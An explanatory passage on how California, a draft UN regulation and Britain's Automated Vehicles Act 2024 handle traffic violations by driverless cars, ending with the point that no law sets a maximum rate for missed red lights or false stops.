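A driverless car has no driver to ticket. DeGeurin (2026), in *What happens when driverless cars break the law?*, writes that police and states are still working out how to penalise the companies. Since July 2026, California police have been able to issue a notice of noncompliance to the manufacturer when a driverless car breaks a traffic law. The notice is not a fine, but the state's Department of Motor Vehicles can consider it when deciding whether to restrict or suspend the company's permit. Police could issue one for blocking traffic at a green light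 as well as for running a red. Notices cover only the violations that officers see, so they can't be used to calculate an error rate.

A United Nations working party completed a draft global regulation on automated driving in January 2026 and sent it to the UN's vehicle-regulation forum for a vote in June. The draft would require manufacturers to present a safety case, have a system for managing safety and monitor their cars in use. Under the draft, a car should drive at least as safely as a competent and careful human and obey traffic rules.

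Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 uses a similar standard. The government must set safety principles under which self-driving cars are at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. A company will need authorisation for its cars and will be responsible for how they drive. The regulator will be able to fine the company or suspend the authorisation. Withholding safety information or giving false information can be a crime. The government plans to bring the full system into force in the second half of 2027.

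None of these laws sets a maximum rate for missed red lights or for false stops at green lights. Traffic law forbids every violation, but no test can prove a rate of zero. British regulators could quantify their standard by measuring how often careful drivers cross on red, and how often they stop at a clear green, at the same signals where companies test their cars.
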